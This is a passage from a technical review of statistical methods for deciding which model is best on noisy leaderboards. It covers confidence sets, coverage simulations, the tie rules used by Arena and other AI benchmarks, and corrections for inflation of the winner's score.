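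The first-place set of Mogstad and colleagues already guarantees uniform coverage of the whole set M* for a fixed number of models, although Kim and Ramdas call their own construction "the first correct and nontrivial approach to guarantee uniform coverage" in this sense. On a small leaderboard, the first-place set also requires a smaller deficit to exclude a model than their construction does.

### Models that rarely disagree

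Near-duplicate models are a problem for most of these methods, as they are for the model confidence set. The analyst has to merge entries with identical results first, and the normal approximation is less reliable for entries that disagree on only a few items.

Suppose two equally good versions of a model disagree on seven of 500 items, and one version passes all seven. Its lead is 2.7 standard errors, enough to remove the other at a threshold of 2.57. Given seven disagreements, there is a 1 in 64 chance that one version or the other passes all seven. Under the normal approximation, a lead beyond the threshold would have only about a 1 in 100 chance.

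*Winners with Confidence* assumes a minimum for the smallest eigenvalue of the scores' covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the scores vary least. This eigenvalue is at most half the variance of the difference between any two models' scores, so if two versions of a model disagree on 1% of pass/fail items, it is at most 0.005. This violates the assumption even if both versions are too weak to have much effect on the comparisons at the top.

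Kim and Ramdas's basic test has a milder condition. For normally distributed scores, it allows correlations to approach one at any rate, as long as the differences have some variance. For pass/fail items, it requires the expected number of items on which the models disagree to grow without limit. Two similar models may disagree on only a handful of items in a 500-item benchmark. Kim and Ramdas's two-step theorem is stricter and requires the share of disagreements to stay above a fixed minimum.

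For pass/fail benchmarks, an exact test avoids the normal approximation. Chetverikov and colleagues describe it for polls in which each voter chooses one party, but the same calculation works for items on which two models disagree. If S items separate the two models and model k alone passes X of them, the p-value for the claim that k is no better than j is

p = the probability of at least X heads in S tosses of a fair coin.

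The p-value is valid for any number of independently drawn items. With four models, there are 12 ordered pairs, so splitting 5% equally among them tests each pair at the 0.42% level. Removing a model only when some rival passes this test against it gives at least 95% coverage of M*, by the Bonferroni argument. If two models disagree on seven items and the rival wins all seven, the p-value is 0.78% and the other model stays in the set. Winning eight out of eight lowers the p-value to 0.39%, which is enough to remove it. Two entries with identical results never remove each other.

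On the invented leaderboard, A passes about 66 items that D fails, and D passes about 36 that A fails. The p-value is about 0.2%, so the exact method removes D, and the group is again {A, B, C}. A model here must trail by about 5.6 points to be removed by the exact method, half a point more than with the single critical value.

*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) also offers guarantees that do not rely on large samples. The method simulates the noise behind the scores and keeps every ranking that is consistent with the data under some plausible value of that noise. It requires the noise to follow a known distribution and all true scores to be distinct, although they can be very close. The paper's worked example uses independent normal populations with known variances. Most benchmarks do not meet these conditions, because the models are tested on the same items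 and the joint distribution of their passes and failures is unknown. Estimating that distribution from the scores would bring back a large-sample approximation.

### The cost in set size

Kim and Ramdas compare the methods on two classification contests for students. The 2023 contest had 44 models and 183 test cases, and the 2024 contest had 39 models and 1,236 cases. The table gives the average number of models in the 95% set over 100 repetitions.

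| Method | 2023 contest | 2024 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-adjusted split test, averaged over 50 splits | 17.4 | 19.9 |
| Weighted blend of rivals | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| Rank sets from csranks | 38.6 | 28.7 |
| Pairwise tests with Bonferroni correction | 41 | 30 |
| Model confidence set | 43 | 37 |

The differences are large, but nobody knows which models were truly best, so these data cannot show whether the smaller sets included them. The methods also have different targets, since the model confidence set is designed to cover all the best models together, while the comparison uses the other four methods to cover each best model separately.

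The next table compares the guarantees. Where an entry has two numbers, they show how many points behind a model must be to be removed, first on a leaderboard of four models and then on one of ten. The calculations assume 500 items and a paired standard error of 2.0 points. For the split tests, they also assume equal gaps in both halves.

| Procedure | Target | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
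|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single critical value, or first-place set of Mogstad and colleagues | All best models | Uniform in large samples | Accurate joint critical value; no identical entries | 5.1 and 6.3 |
| Step-down version | All best models | Uniform in large samples | Same as above | Slightly smaller groups; more computation |
| MCB | Each best model | Exact under its assumptions | Normal errors with equal, known standard errors | 4.1 and 4.8 |
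| Ellipsoid of Chatzi and colleagues | All true ranks | Large samples | Normal approximation for win rates | 6.2 and 8.6 |
| Weighted blend of Zhang and colleagues | Each best model | Large samples | Bounded scores; no near-duplicates; suitable λ | Depends on λ and the rivals |
| Split test of Kim and Ramdas | Each best model | Uniform in large samples, for any number of models | Many disagreements between models | 4.7 and 4.7; depends on the split |
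| One-step version | All best models | Uniform in large samples | Normal approximation accurate at a stricter level | 6.3 and 7.3 |
| Two-step version | All best models | Uniform in large samples | Few tied best models; disagreements not too rare | At most the one-step deficit |
| Champion test of Takatsu and Kuchibhotla | Each best model | Uniform in large samples | Independent halves; normal approximation | 4.7 and 4.7, measured against the champion |
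| Exact pairwise tests | All best models | Any number of items | Independent pass/fail items | About 5.6 and 6.8 |
| Rank sets of Chandra and Xie | All true ranks | Any number of items | Known noise distribution; distinct true scores | Conditions rarely fit benchmarks |

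## Simulations that measure coverage against a known truth

Most guarantees for near ties hold only in large samples, while a benchmark has a fixed and often small number of items. A simulation can measure coverage at that size. The researcher chooses the true scores, generates many datasets, applies the procedure to each one and counts how often the reported set contains what it should. With 2,500 datasets and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. A more serious limitation than this sampling error is that the result holds only for the cases tried.

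### The original simulations and a programming error

Hansen and colleagues tested the model confidence set on 10, 40 and 100 models with 250 observations each, a common sample size in macroeconomics. They set the nominal level at 90%, generated 2,500 datasets for each setting and drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples from each dataset. They spaced the models' true losses evenly from best to worst, and varied the width of that range, the correlation between models, and how much the variance of the losses changed over time.

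The following results are for constant variance and a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the paired standard error equals the standard error of a single model's score, as on the invented leaderboard. Coverage here means the set contained all the best models. Every row has one best model except the first, where all the models are tied.

| Distance from best to worst, in standard errors | Coverage, 10 models | Average set size | Coverage, 100 models | Average set size |
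|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 9.7 | 87.0% | 96.8 |
| 5 | 98.8% | 4.7 | 97.6% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 2.4 | 97.5% | 23.0 |
| 20 | 100% | 1.3 | 97.8% | 12.4 |
| 40 | 100% | 1.0 | 98.4% | 6.4 |

The code behind the table's reassuring results did not run the procedure that the paper describes. Hansen and colleagues explain in their 2014 corrigendum that the code paired the elimination rule of the maximum t statistic with a test based on the minimum t statistic. The minimum statistic picks out the model furthest ahead of the average, but the rule removes the model furthest behind it. The pair therefore lacks coherency, the link between test and removal that Theorem 2 relies on.

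Suppose W scores 74.0%, Y and Z score 70.0%, and X scores 69.5%, with a paired standard error of 2.0 points. W is 2.6 standard errors above the average of the four, which exceeds the critical value of about 2.24, so the mismatched test rejects equality. The rule then removes X, which is only 1.1 standard errors below the average. If W and X are truly the two best models, X has been wrongly removed because W scored high by luck. Neither of the correct tests would have rejected equality.

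Some of the published figures are still usable. When all the models are tied, removing any model loses a best one, so the mismatch does not affect coverage. The losses in this simulation are also symmetrical, so the largest and smallest t statistics behave as mirror images. The first row should therefore hold for the correct maximum t statistic too. Coverage was between 87.0% and 89.8% across all the settings with constant variance and a complete tie. The shortfall of up to three points is small, but too large to be simulation error. Coverage in a complete tie was 93.1% to 97.5% when the variance changed strongly over time.

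The corrigendum reports that the mismatch produced poor coverage in some simulations. Those with evenly spaced losses were probably not among them, since coverage there never fell below 96.9% once the models differed. A second design used ten models. One, two or five were best, and the rest were worse by a fifth of a standard deviation of the loss. With five best models, the original paper describes coverage as reasonably close to 90%, "except for the very short sample sizes". Short samples with several best models are also where the mismatch should reduce coverage most, because real gaps between models make the test reject often, while noise can still easily make a best model rank last.

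Hansen and colleagues reran the affected simulations with both correct pairings and put the new tables in a supplement. They report that the maximum t statistic is conservative and gives relatively large sets, while the range statistic, which they now recommend, gives smaller sets with proper coverage. Apart from the first row, the set sizes in the table above are not a reliable guide to how many models either version would keep.

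Another experiment in the 2011 paper used the range statistic, so the error did not affect it. The task was to choose among 12 regressions when only one of six candidate variables influenced the outcome. Hansen and colleagues generated 10,000 datasets for each setting, with 50, 100 or 500 observations, and again aimed for 90% coverage. When the criterion penalised unnecessary variables, a single regression was best, and the set contained it in essentially every dataset.

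When the criterion measured only fit, the six regressions that included the real variable tied for best. Each stayed in the set in at least 99.8% of datasets, so the set must have contained all six at least 99% of the time. Coverage was far above 90% because some regressions contained all the variables of others, which makes the bootstrap critical values too high. In a further simulation where no regression contained all the variables of another, which the paper mentions but does not tabulate, coverage converged to 90%.

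The high coverage came with little power in small samples. With 50 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between the variables, regressions that used the wrong variables stayed in the set in 90% to 96% of datasets. With 500 observations, the figure was below 1%. The version of the range statistic in this experiment compares penalised likelihoods and does not divide the differences by their standard errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about average benchmark scores.

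### When few observations carry the information

Later simulations found that the procedure can perform poorly when most of the data contain little information about which model is better. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, applied the model confidence set to one-day-ahead forecasts of rare financial losses. One such forecast is value-at-risk, a threshold that the daily result should fall below on only a small share of days, here 1%, 2.5%, 5% or 10%. Another is expected shortfall, the average result on those days. The simulations used the maximum t statistic, with results for the range statistic in an appendix.

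Bauer measures coverage, under the name "potency", and also records how often the procedure eliminates each model, because the average set size doesn't show which of the weaker models survive. At the 1% and 2.5% levels, the procedure had little power to remove models that underestimated the risk. With up to two years of daily data, the test statistics were heavily skewed, and the tests were sometimes significant in the wrong direction. The procedure worked better with more data and at less extreme levels, but reliable conclusions about the most extreme risks required several years of data.

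In an invented example of this mechanism, a cautious forecaster's loss is one unit higher than its rival's on 99% of days and 150 units lower on the other 1%. On average, the cautious forecaster is better by about half a unit per day. The chance that a sample contains none of those rare days is 8% over a year of 250 trading days and 0.7% over two years. In such a sample, the better forecaster does worse every day, and a test will remove it with high confidence. Bootstrapping cannot reveal the problem, because every resample consists of the same ordinary days.

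This problem affects pass/fail benchmarks less, because the difference between two models on an item is always −1, 0 or 1, so no single item can outweigh a hundred others. A benchmark that weights tasks by their monetary value could behave much more like the financial data, as could a comparison of near-duplicate models, whose results differ on only a handful of items.

### Bootstrap rank intervals with tied models

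The simulation evidence is much less favourable for intervals taken directly from bootstrap ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini compared such intervals with a method that counts significant differences. It compares a model with every other model using paired t-tests and adjusts the p-values with Holm's procedure, which applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser threshold to each subsequent one.

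The simulations had 10 or 30 models, each with 10 or 200 observations. To create ties, the researchers replaced the true scores of a proportion of the models with the average of those scores. They repeated each configuration 500 times at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 98%. Coverage is the share of models whose interval contains their true rank, averaged over the repetitions, so it applies to models individually.

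Over all configurations, the bootstrap intervals had an average coverage of 98.4% without ties and 66.1% with ties. The corrected tests averaged 99.9% without ties and 98.4% with ties. The next table gives the results at the 95% level when the models' errors were uncorrelated. Each range spans the results for three amounts of noise.

| Models | Observations per model | Bootstrap, no ties | Bootstrap, ties | Corrected tests, no ties | Corrected tests, ties |
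|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 98–99% | 71% | 100% | 98–99% |
| 10 | 200 | 100% | 76–77% | 100% | 98–99% |
| 30 | 10 | 96–97% | 57% | 100% | 99% |
| 30 | 200 | 99–100% | 57–58% | 100% | 99% |

With 30 models, twenty times as much data hardly improved the bootstrap's coverage, as theory predicts. Raising the confidence level also helped little. With 200 observations, coverage was 55% to 56% at the 90% level and 64% to 65% at the 98% level. Correlation between the models' errors barely changed the results. When there were ties, the bootstrap's coverage varied widely around its average from setting to setting, with a standard deviation of up to 39 points. Without ties, the standard deviation was almost zero, so the number of tied models probably matters a great deal.

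The corrected tests achieve their coverage with wider intervals than the bootstrap's. At the 95% level, with 30 untied models, 10 observations and the most noise, their average interval spanned 50% of the possible range of ranks, compared with 20% for the bootstrap. With ties and 200 observations, the averages were closer, at 33% and 25%.

These coverage figures depend on a strict definition of true rank. Neuhof and Benjamini count an interval as correct only if it contains every position that a tied group shares. The looser definition requires only the group's top position.

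The published figures limit how much of the low coverage the strict definition can explain. An interval for a tied model can miss the top of the group's range, the bottom, or both. Because the simulated errors are symmetrical, intervals should miss the top about as often as the bottom, so at least half of all misses should include the top. With an overall miss rate of 33.9%, at least about 17% of intervals would still miss the top position. The looser definition could therefore raise average coverage from 66% to at most about 83%. With 30 models at the 95% level, it could raise coverage to at most about 79%.

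The true improvement is probably smaller for large ties, where a single interval often excludes both the top and bottom tied ranks. In a 30-way tie, a model whose observed score equals its true score typically comes first in fewer than 2.5% of resamples and last in fewer than 2.5%. Its 95% interval therefore excludes both rank 1 and rank 30, and is wrong under either definition. With only two tied models, the same bootstrap method reaches its nominal 95% coverage. The low coverage comes mainly from the number of tied models, though the choice of definition can make the problem look up to twice as large.

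If a leaderboard puts every model whose interval starts at rank 1 in its top group, it leaves out a best model whenever that model's interval excludes rank 1. The looser definition is therefore the relevant one for the top group. But the ties in these simulations could occur anywhere in the ranking, and the figures are for single models, not whole tied groups.

Neuhof and Benjamini also tested intervals for the rank a model would obtain on a new task. They built the intervals from 20 or 60 of 1,000 simulated tasks, repeated this 100 times, and checked the intervals on 100 other tasks. Average coverage was 85% to 100% when the stated coverage was 60% to 68%, and 69% to 99% when it was 40% to 48%. The method is therefore very cautious, but high coverage of ranks on new tasks does not mean that a top group contains the best model on the observed tasks.

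### Winners on simulated leaderboards

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), more directly addresses which model is best on an AI benchmark. It uses data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compares openly available language models. When the prompts were resampled, the reported winner was the truly best model only 0% to 58% of the time. The study adapts multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) to paired bootstrap data. On synthetic data and six calibrated leaderboard tasks, the resulting 95% confidence sets achieved at least 95% coverage. The sets for the benchmarks contained 8 to 35 models.

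The study compares the 0–58% with a nominal 95%, but that 95% applies to the interval around each model's score, and picking the model with the highest score has no confidence level. The low figures measure how crowded the top of the leaderboard is. The MCB result does test coverage, because its nominal 95% applies to the confidence set.

Crowding alone can't easily explain a rate of zero. When all the models have similar errors, the best one is at least as likely as any other to finish first, so among 35 close models it should do so at least about 3% of the time. Very uneven errors, or an arbitrary rule for breaking exact ties, could lower the rate. Coverage also required long lists, of 8 to 35 models. A user who receives a list of 35 can be fairly confident that it includes the best model but still has to choose among them.

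Calibrating a simulation to a real leaderboard can make the problem too easy. The observed scores contain noise, so a simulation that uses them as the true scores treats gaps caused by noise as real. Suppose 35 models are exactly tied, and the model-specific error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The highest observed score will be about 3 points above the group's average. In the calibrated simulation, that model's true score is about 3 points above average, so the simulation no longer includes the 35-way tie, which is the hardest case for many rules. Good coverage in such a simulation is therefore weak evidence of good coverage under exact ties, unless the researcher adds ties deliberately.

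Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to SWE-bench Verified, but they measured errors in scores and did not report how often the leading tier contained the best entry. They fitted an ability to each entry and a difficulty to each task, then generated 100 synthetic benchmarks with known true scores. The winner's observed score was too high by 1.41 points on average. Their correction, which uses the m-out-of-n bootstrap, reduced this bias to 0.21 points. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of the error, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so most of the uncertainty about the winner's score remained.

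Real data can show whether a correction reduces bias, but not whether a confidence set has the right coverage. Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The second half can be used to measure this error because it gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's score. Measuring coverage requires knowing which model is truly best, and the second half can't show that because its highest score is also partly due to luck.

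### No direct test on benchmark items

No published study appears to have measured the coverage of the original model confidence set on AI benchmark items with known true scores, but existing simulations answer parts of the question. When all the models are equal, coverage depends only on the first test, and Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models is a close substitute. A set built from its Bonferroni-corrected tests would have kept all four models in 95.8% of runs, so the normal approximation evidently works well enough there. The simulation does not include the lower thresholds that the model confidence set uses after each elimination, or models that rarely disagree.

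An exact calculation can give the coverage for two equally good models and 500 pass/fail items. In this case, the model confidence set reduces to a single test, and coverage depends on the number of items on which the models disagree. The calculation uses the normal critical value of 1.96, but a bootstrapped value could differ when disagreements are rare.

| Items on which the models disagree | Least uneven split that removes a model | Chance of keeping both |
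|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 0 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 7 to 1 | 93.0% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 95.9% |
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 94.3% |

With about 100 disagreements, as between A and B on the invented leaderboard, coverage is close to 95%. With four disagreements, the procedure removes a best model one time in eight, and with three or fewer it never removes either model. Pass/fail scoring therefore causes little trouble for ordinary pairs of models, but results for near-duplicates can be unreliable, and adding items helps only if the models disagree on some of them.

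*Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025), a version of Kim and Ramdas's paper on split-sample tests, compares two-step and one-step sets in simulations. Joint coverage is the probability that a set contains all the best models, and it was much closer to the nominal level for the two-step set. This result is evidence about split-sample sets, not about procedures that choose their next test from the same data.

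Khosravi and Huo use simulated benchmark items to study rank sets based on Holm's procedure. They draw each item's difficulty d from a standard normal distribution, and a model with ability ω passes the item with probability 1/(1 + e^−(ω − d)). All models face the same item difficulties, so their results are correlated. The same method could generate data to test the model confidence set on exact ties and on gaps of half a standard error, the cases its proof leaves open.

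The generator would need one change, a stronger correlation between models' results. For two models that each pass about 70% of the items, it produces a correlation of only about 0.16, whereas Wang's rule of thumb for real benchmarks implies about 0.5. Its models pass or fail independently once an item's difficulty is fixed, so even two models of identical ability disagree on many items. Real leaderboards contain several versions of the same model that fail the same items for the same reasons. A test without this dependence would produce sets that are too large and would miss the near-duplicates for which the calculation above gives the lowest coverage.

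## What published leaderboards report as a tie

The coverage of a real leaderboard's top group cannot be observed, but we can calculate how the leaderboard's rule would group models whose true scores are known. Most rules in use start from one interval per model and derive ties from overlaps between scores or ranks. The percentage reported with these rules is usually not the probability that the top group contains the best models.

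### The rules in use

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, bootstraps a 95% interval for the score of each of its 39 models. A model is in the top tier, tied for first, if its interval overlaps the leader's. This tier has one model for summarisation, 16 for question answering, seven for topic extraction and ten for the three tasks combined. The question-answering intervals are typically 0.028 wide on a 0-to-1 scale, so a model is in the top tier for that task if it scores within about 0.028 of the leader. The 95% applies only to each model's score, and *MÖVE* states no confidence level for the tier as a whole.

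Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks people to vote between two models' answers and turns the votes into scores. It prints a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, calculated from the models' confidence intervals. The best rank in a model's spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of that model's interval. Arena defines two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

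This definition can tie models whose score intervals do not overlap. Suppose models X, Y and Z score 1,500, 1,492 and 1,484, each plus or minus 6 points. X's interval starts at 1,494, above the end of Z's at 1,490, and Y's overlaps both. X's rank spread is 1 to 2 and Z's is 2 to 3. Both include rank 2, so X and Z count as tied.

A better top group on Arena is the set of models whose rank spread starts at 1, here X and Y. It usually matches the set of models whose intervals overlap the leader's, but the two can differ when a new model with few votes takes the lead. Suppose the new model scores 1,510 ± 25, and two established models score 1,500 ± 5 and 1,488 ± 5. *MÖVE*'s rule would keep the third model because its interval overlaps the leader's. But the third model's best rank on Arena is 2, because the second model's interval lies entirely above its own.

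Arena presents the rank spread as the best and worst rank a model could have. A model's true rank is guaranteed to fall in that range if every model's interval contains its true score. But the example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, computes a 95% interval for each model separately. With 20 models and independent errors, all 20 intervals contain their true scores only about 36% of the time. The rank spreads are right more often than that, because an interval can miss its true score without changing which intervals overlap. Neither the description of the method nor Arena's help page gives a joint confidence level. The intervals also account only for random variation in the votes and not, for example, for a developer's choice of which privately tested version to release.

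Other leaderboards take rank intervals directly from resamples. For its *Ranking Confidence Explorer*, LM Market Cap reruns its scoring thousands of times "with slight variations" and says that the true rank lies in the 90% spread "in 9 out of 10 cases". That claim holds only if the variations are as large as the real sampling error, and even then it can fail when models are tied, as it did in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations.

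*AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting documents to HTML, draws 2,000 resamples of its 1,113 pages, keeping all the comparisons on a page together, and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. It cautions that these are separate intervals for each model, not simultaneous tests of every pair, and that a model that comes first in every resample is not certain to be the best. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests seven models on finding the causes of data faults, resamples the 13 environments that its tasks come from. Its top and bottom models have separate rank intervals, while the intervals of neighbouring models in the middle overlap. It concludes that the leaderboard separates bands of capability, not exact ranks.

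| Source | Basis for a tie | What the percentage describes |
|---|---|---|
| *MÖVE* | Score interval overlaps the leader's | 95% for each model's score |
| Arena | Rank spreads overlap | 95% for each model's score, in the published code |
| LM Market Cap | None; gives a rank spread | 90%, presented as coverage of the true rank |
| *AmbiHTMLBench* | None; gives rank intervals | 95% of a model's resampled ranks |
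| Xu and colleagues | Rank intervals share a common rank | 80% of a model's resampled ranks |

### How often the overlap rule keeps every best model

Suppose each model's score has the same standard error. Two 95% intervals then separate only when the scores differ by more than 3.92 (twice 1.96) standard errors, so the overlap rule keeps every model exactly when the gap between the highest and lowest scores is at most 3.92 standard errors. If the models are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, this gap follows the distribution of the range, which also gave the critical values for the model confidence set.

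| Equally good models | 95th percentile of the range, in standard errors | Chance that the rule keeps all, independent errors | Same, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.77 | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 3.86 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 4.03 | 94% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 4.47 | 85% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 5.01 | 62% | 99% |

With independent errors, coverage of all the best models falls below 95% once six models are tied. Coverage of any one model is higher. In the 20-way tie, the rule keeps each model in the group in about 96.5% of draws, but it keeps all 20 in only 62%.

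Testing the models on the same items raises coverage. A correlation of ρ between every pair of models multiplies the range of their scores by √(1 − ρ) without changing the width of each model's interval. At a correlation of 0.5, which fits Wang's rule of thumb for real benchmarks, coverage stays above 95% until slightly more than 40 models are tied. A top tier on *MÖVE* could therefore have about 95% coverage even if all 39 models were equally good, provided their scores are this strongly correlated and their intervals are equally wide. With 20 tied models, a correlation of about 0.39 would be enough for 95% coverage.

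Arena's scores lack this protection. Each vote compares two models, so chance variation that raises one model's score lowers the other's. If K equally strong models are all compared with each other equally often and their scores are centred on zero, the correlation between two models' errors is −1/(K − 1). This is almost zero on a large leaderboard, so the column for independent errors is the better guide to a top group formed from Arena's intervals.

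When models are scored on the same items, treating overlapping intervals as a tie gives extra coverage but misses clear differences. On the invented leaderboard, where each score and each paired difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 7.8 points. With a single critical value for all pairs, which already guarantees joint coverage, a difference of 5.1 points is enough to separate two models.

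The loss can be much larger for similar models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The first and second models differ by 1.18 points and have a correlation of 0.92. Kotawala's figures imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for each score, so the two intervals would overlap at any gap below about 1.5 points, and the models would be tied under an overlap rule. Yet in a paired comparison, the first model leads by more than six standard errors, even after adjusting for clustering by subject. Because correlations vary this much, no single correction for them can make the overlap rule accurate for every pair.

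### Tiers built from rank intervals

Xu and colleagues base their tiers on ranks in a report format they call RULER, the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. It uses the m-out-of-n bootstrap, so on SWE-bench Verified each of 5,000 resamples contains 268 of the 500 tasks. The tiers come from four steps:

1. For each model, record how often it takes each rank in the resamples, dividing tied positions equally.
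2. Cut off the lowest and highest 10% of these ranks to get an 80% rank interval.
3. Start a tier with the top-ranked model and move down the leaderboard, adding models as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank.
4. When the next model would leave no shared rank, start a new tier with it.

All models in a tier must have at least one rank in common, so a chain of overlaps cannot join models that share no rank. Models with equal scores always stay in the same tier.

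The common rank can be below first place. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders have rank intervals from 1 to 6, the third entry from 1 to 7 and the fourth from 2 to 13. All 13 members of the leading tier have rank 6 in their intervals, but of the seven highest-ranked entries, only the top three have intervals that include rank 1. The other four belong to the tier because they, like the leaders, could plausibly finish sixth. The tier therefore groups entries that the ranking fails to separate, even if some of them could not plausibly be the best.

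Xu and colleagues use symmetry to prove that, with exact ties and fixed gaps between tiers, the method recovers the true tiers on very large benchmarks. With normal errors, a tied model is as likely to finish a given number of places from the top of its group as from the bottom, so its median rank is the middle of the group. An interval that cuts equal shares off both ends of the rank distribution always includes the median, which means all the group's intervals include the middle rank. Fixed gaps keep the intervals of different groups apart, so the method separates the tiers correctly.

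The same proof works for every percentage between 0 and 100, so even intervals that kept only the middle 1% of the ranks would recover the true tiers in the limit. Coverage approaches 100% at every percentage, so the percentage is not a confidence level. Leeb and colleagues raised the same objection to confidence bounds for variable selection.

Two tied models land in separate tiers if one of them comes first in more than 90% of the resamples. With 500 items and 268 per resample, this requires a lead of about 1.75 standard errors. The leading tier's coverage is the chance that it keeps both models. For benchmarks of realistic size, a normal approximation with Xu and colleagues' default resample size gives the following values.

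| Items | Middle 80% of ranks | Middle 95% of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.5% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.7% |

With the default setting, coverage is well above 80% in all three cases, but it varies with benchmark size. These figures do not apply to larger ties, where the highest and lowest scorers are further apart. Xu and colleagues did not test the coverage of their tiers in simulations, and they state that the rank intervals do not provide simultaneous coverage.

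### Fourteen leaderboards under the same rule

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks covering software engineering, customer service, instruction following and answer quality. The table shows the size of the leading tier when the rank intervals keep 80%, 95% or 99% of the resampled ranks. The last column gives an estimate of how much luck inflates the leader's score.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Tier at 80% | Tier at 95% | Tier at 99% | Inflation, points |
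|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 13 | 24 | 29 | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 6 | 13 | 16 | 1.09 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 0.63 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 1.50 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3.07 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2.20 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.18 |
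| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.53 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.09 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.12 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.11 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 1.90 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 19 | 30 | 42 | 3.86 |

At the default 80% level, 12 of the 14 leading tiers contain more than one model. This is clearest on the 50-item benchmarks, where the leading tier contains five of the seven models on Tau2 Airline and 19 of the 81 on LiveBench Instruction Following.

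On some leaderboards, the choice of percentage matters as much as the data. On SWE-bench Verified, changing it expands the tier from 13 to 29 entries on the same results. The count in "13 models tied for first" therefore depends on both the models and the default percentage. The data can show how large and how stable each tier is, but not whether 13, 24 or 29 entries are enough to include the best one.

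The size of a tier also depends on what the analyst resamples. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories. When Xu and colleagues resampled tasks while keeping the mix of repositories roughly fixed, the leading tier had 12 entries. When they resampled the tasks from each repository as a group, the tier shrank to four entries, although the estimated inflation of the top score hardly changed.

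Part of that drop from 13 to four may come from a difference in noise and not from the repositories. The version that shifts whole repositories adds noise at the scale of all 500 tasks, while the default draws 268 tasks, which makes its resampled scores about 1.4 times as noisy. Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test because 12 repositories are too few for a reliable estimate and their theorem does not cover this case.

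### Inflation of the winning score

The correction for inflation uses the same resamples. For each resample, Xu and colleagues take the model that ranks first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the resample. The average difference is how much luck raises the winner's score in a sample of that size. They multiply this average by √(m/n), where m is the number of items per resample and n is the number in the benchmark, because smaller resamples exaggerate the effect. They calculate a separate correction for each of the other ranks in the same way.

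The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing it to half a point would take roughly 2,500 tasks, assuming the same models and kinds of task.

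The calibrated simulation also tested other corrections. Before correction, the winning score had 1.41 points of bias. The m-out-of-n method left 0.21 points, the ordinary bootstrap left 0.46, and an empirical Bayes method, which pulls scores towards a common average, left 1.10. Repeatedly splitting the tasks and rescaling the difference left 0.06 points, but that correction varied more between datasets, so its typical error was slightly larger than that of the m-out-of-n method.

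The correction can also be too large. In a simulation of two models ten points apart, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 on average. Smaller resamples make this worse. On the pooled LiveBench data, where one model came first in 99% of the default resamples, the estimated inflation rises from 0.12 to 2.58 points when each resample contains ten items instead of 178. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate before averaging over the tied leaders rises only from 1.12 to 1.91 points across the same range.

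Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead exceeds the inflation, and to check the tiers as well. Checking the tiers is essential because a lead of 0.9 points on 500 tasks is only five tasks.

### Separating neighbours

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) shows that a five-task difference on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that one entry is better than another. It compares each of the top 30 entries with the next one down. It uses the exact McNemar test, which is a two-sided version of the coin-toss test on items where two models disagree. None of the 29 pairs differs significantly at the 5% level. In the median pair, the entries disagree on 61 tasks and their scores differ by one task. With 61 disagreements, one entry would have to win at least 39, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points, for the difference to be significant. Comparing entries up to five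 ranks apart also finds no significant differences.

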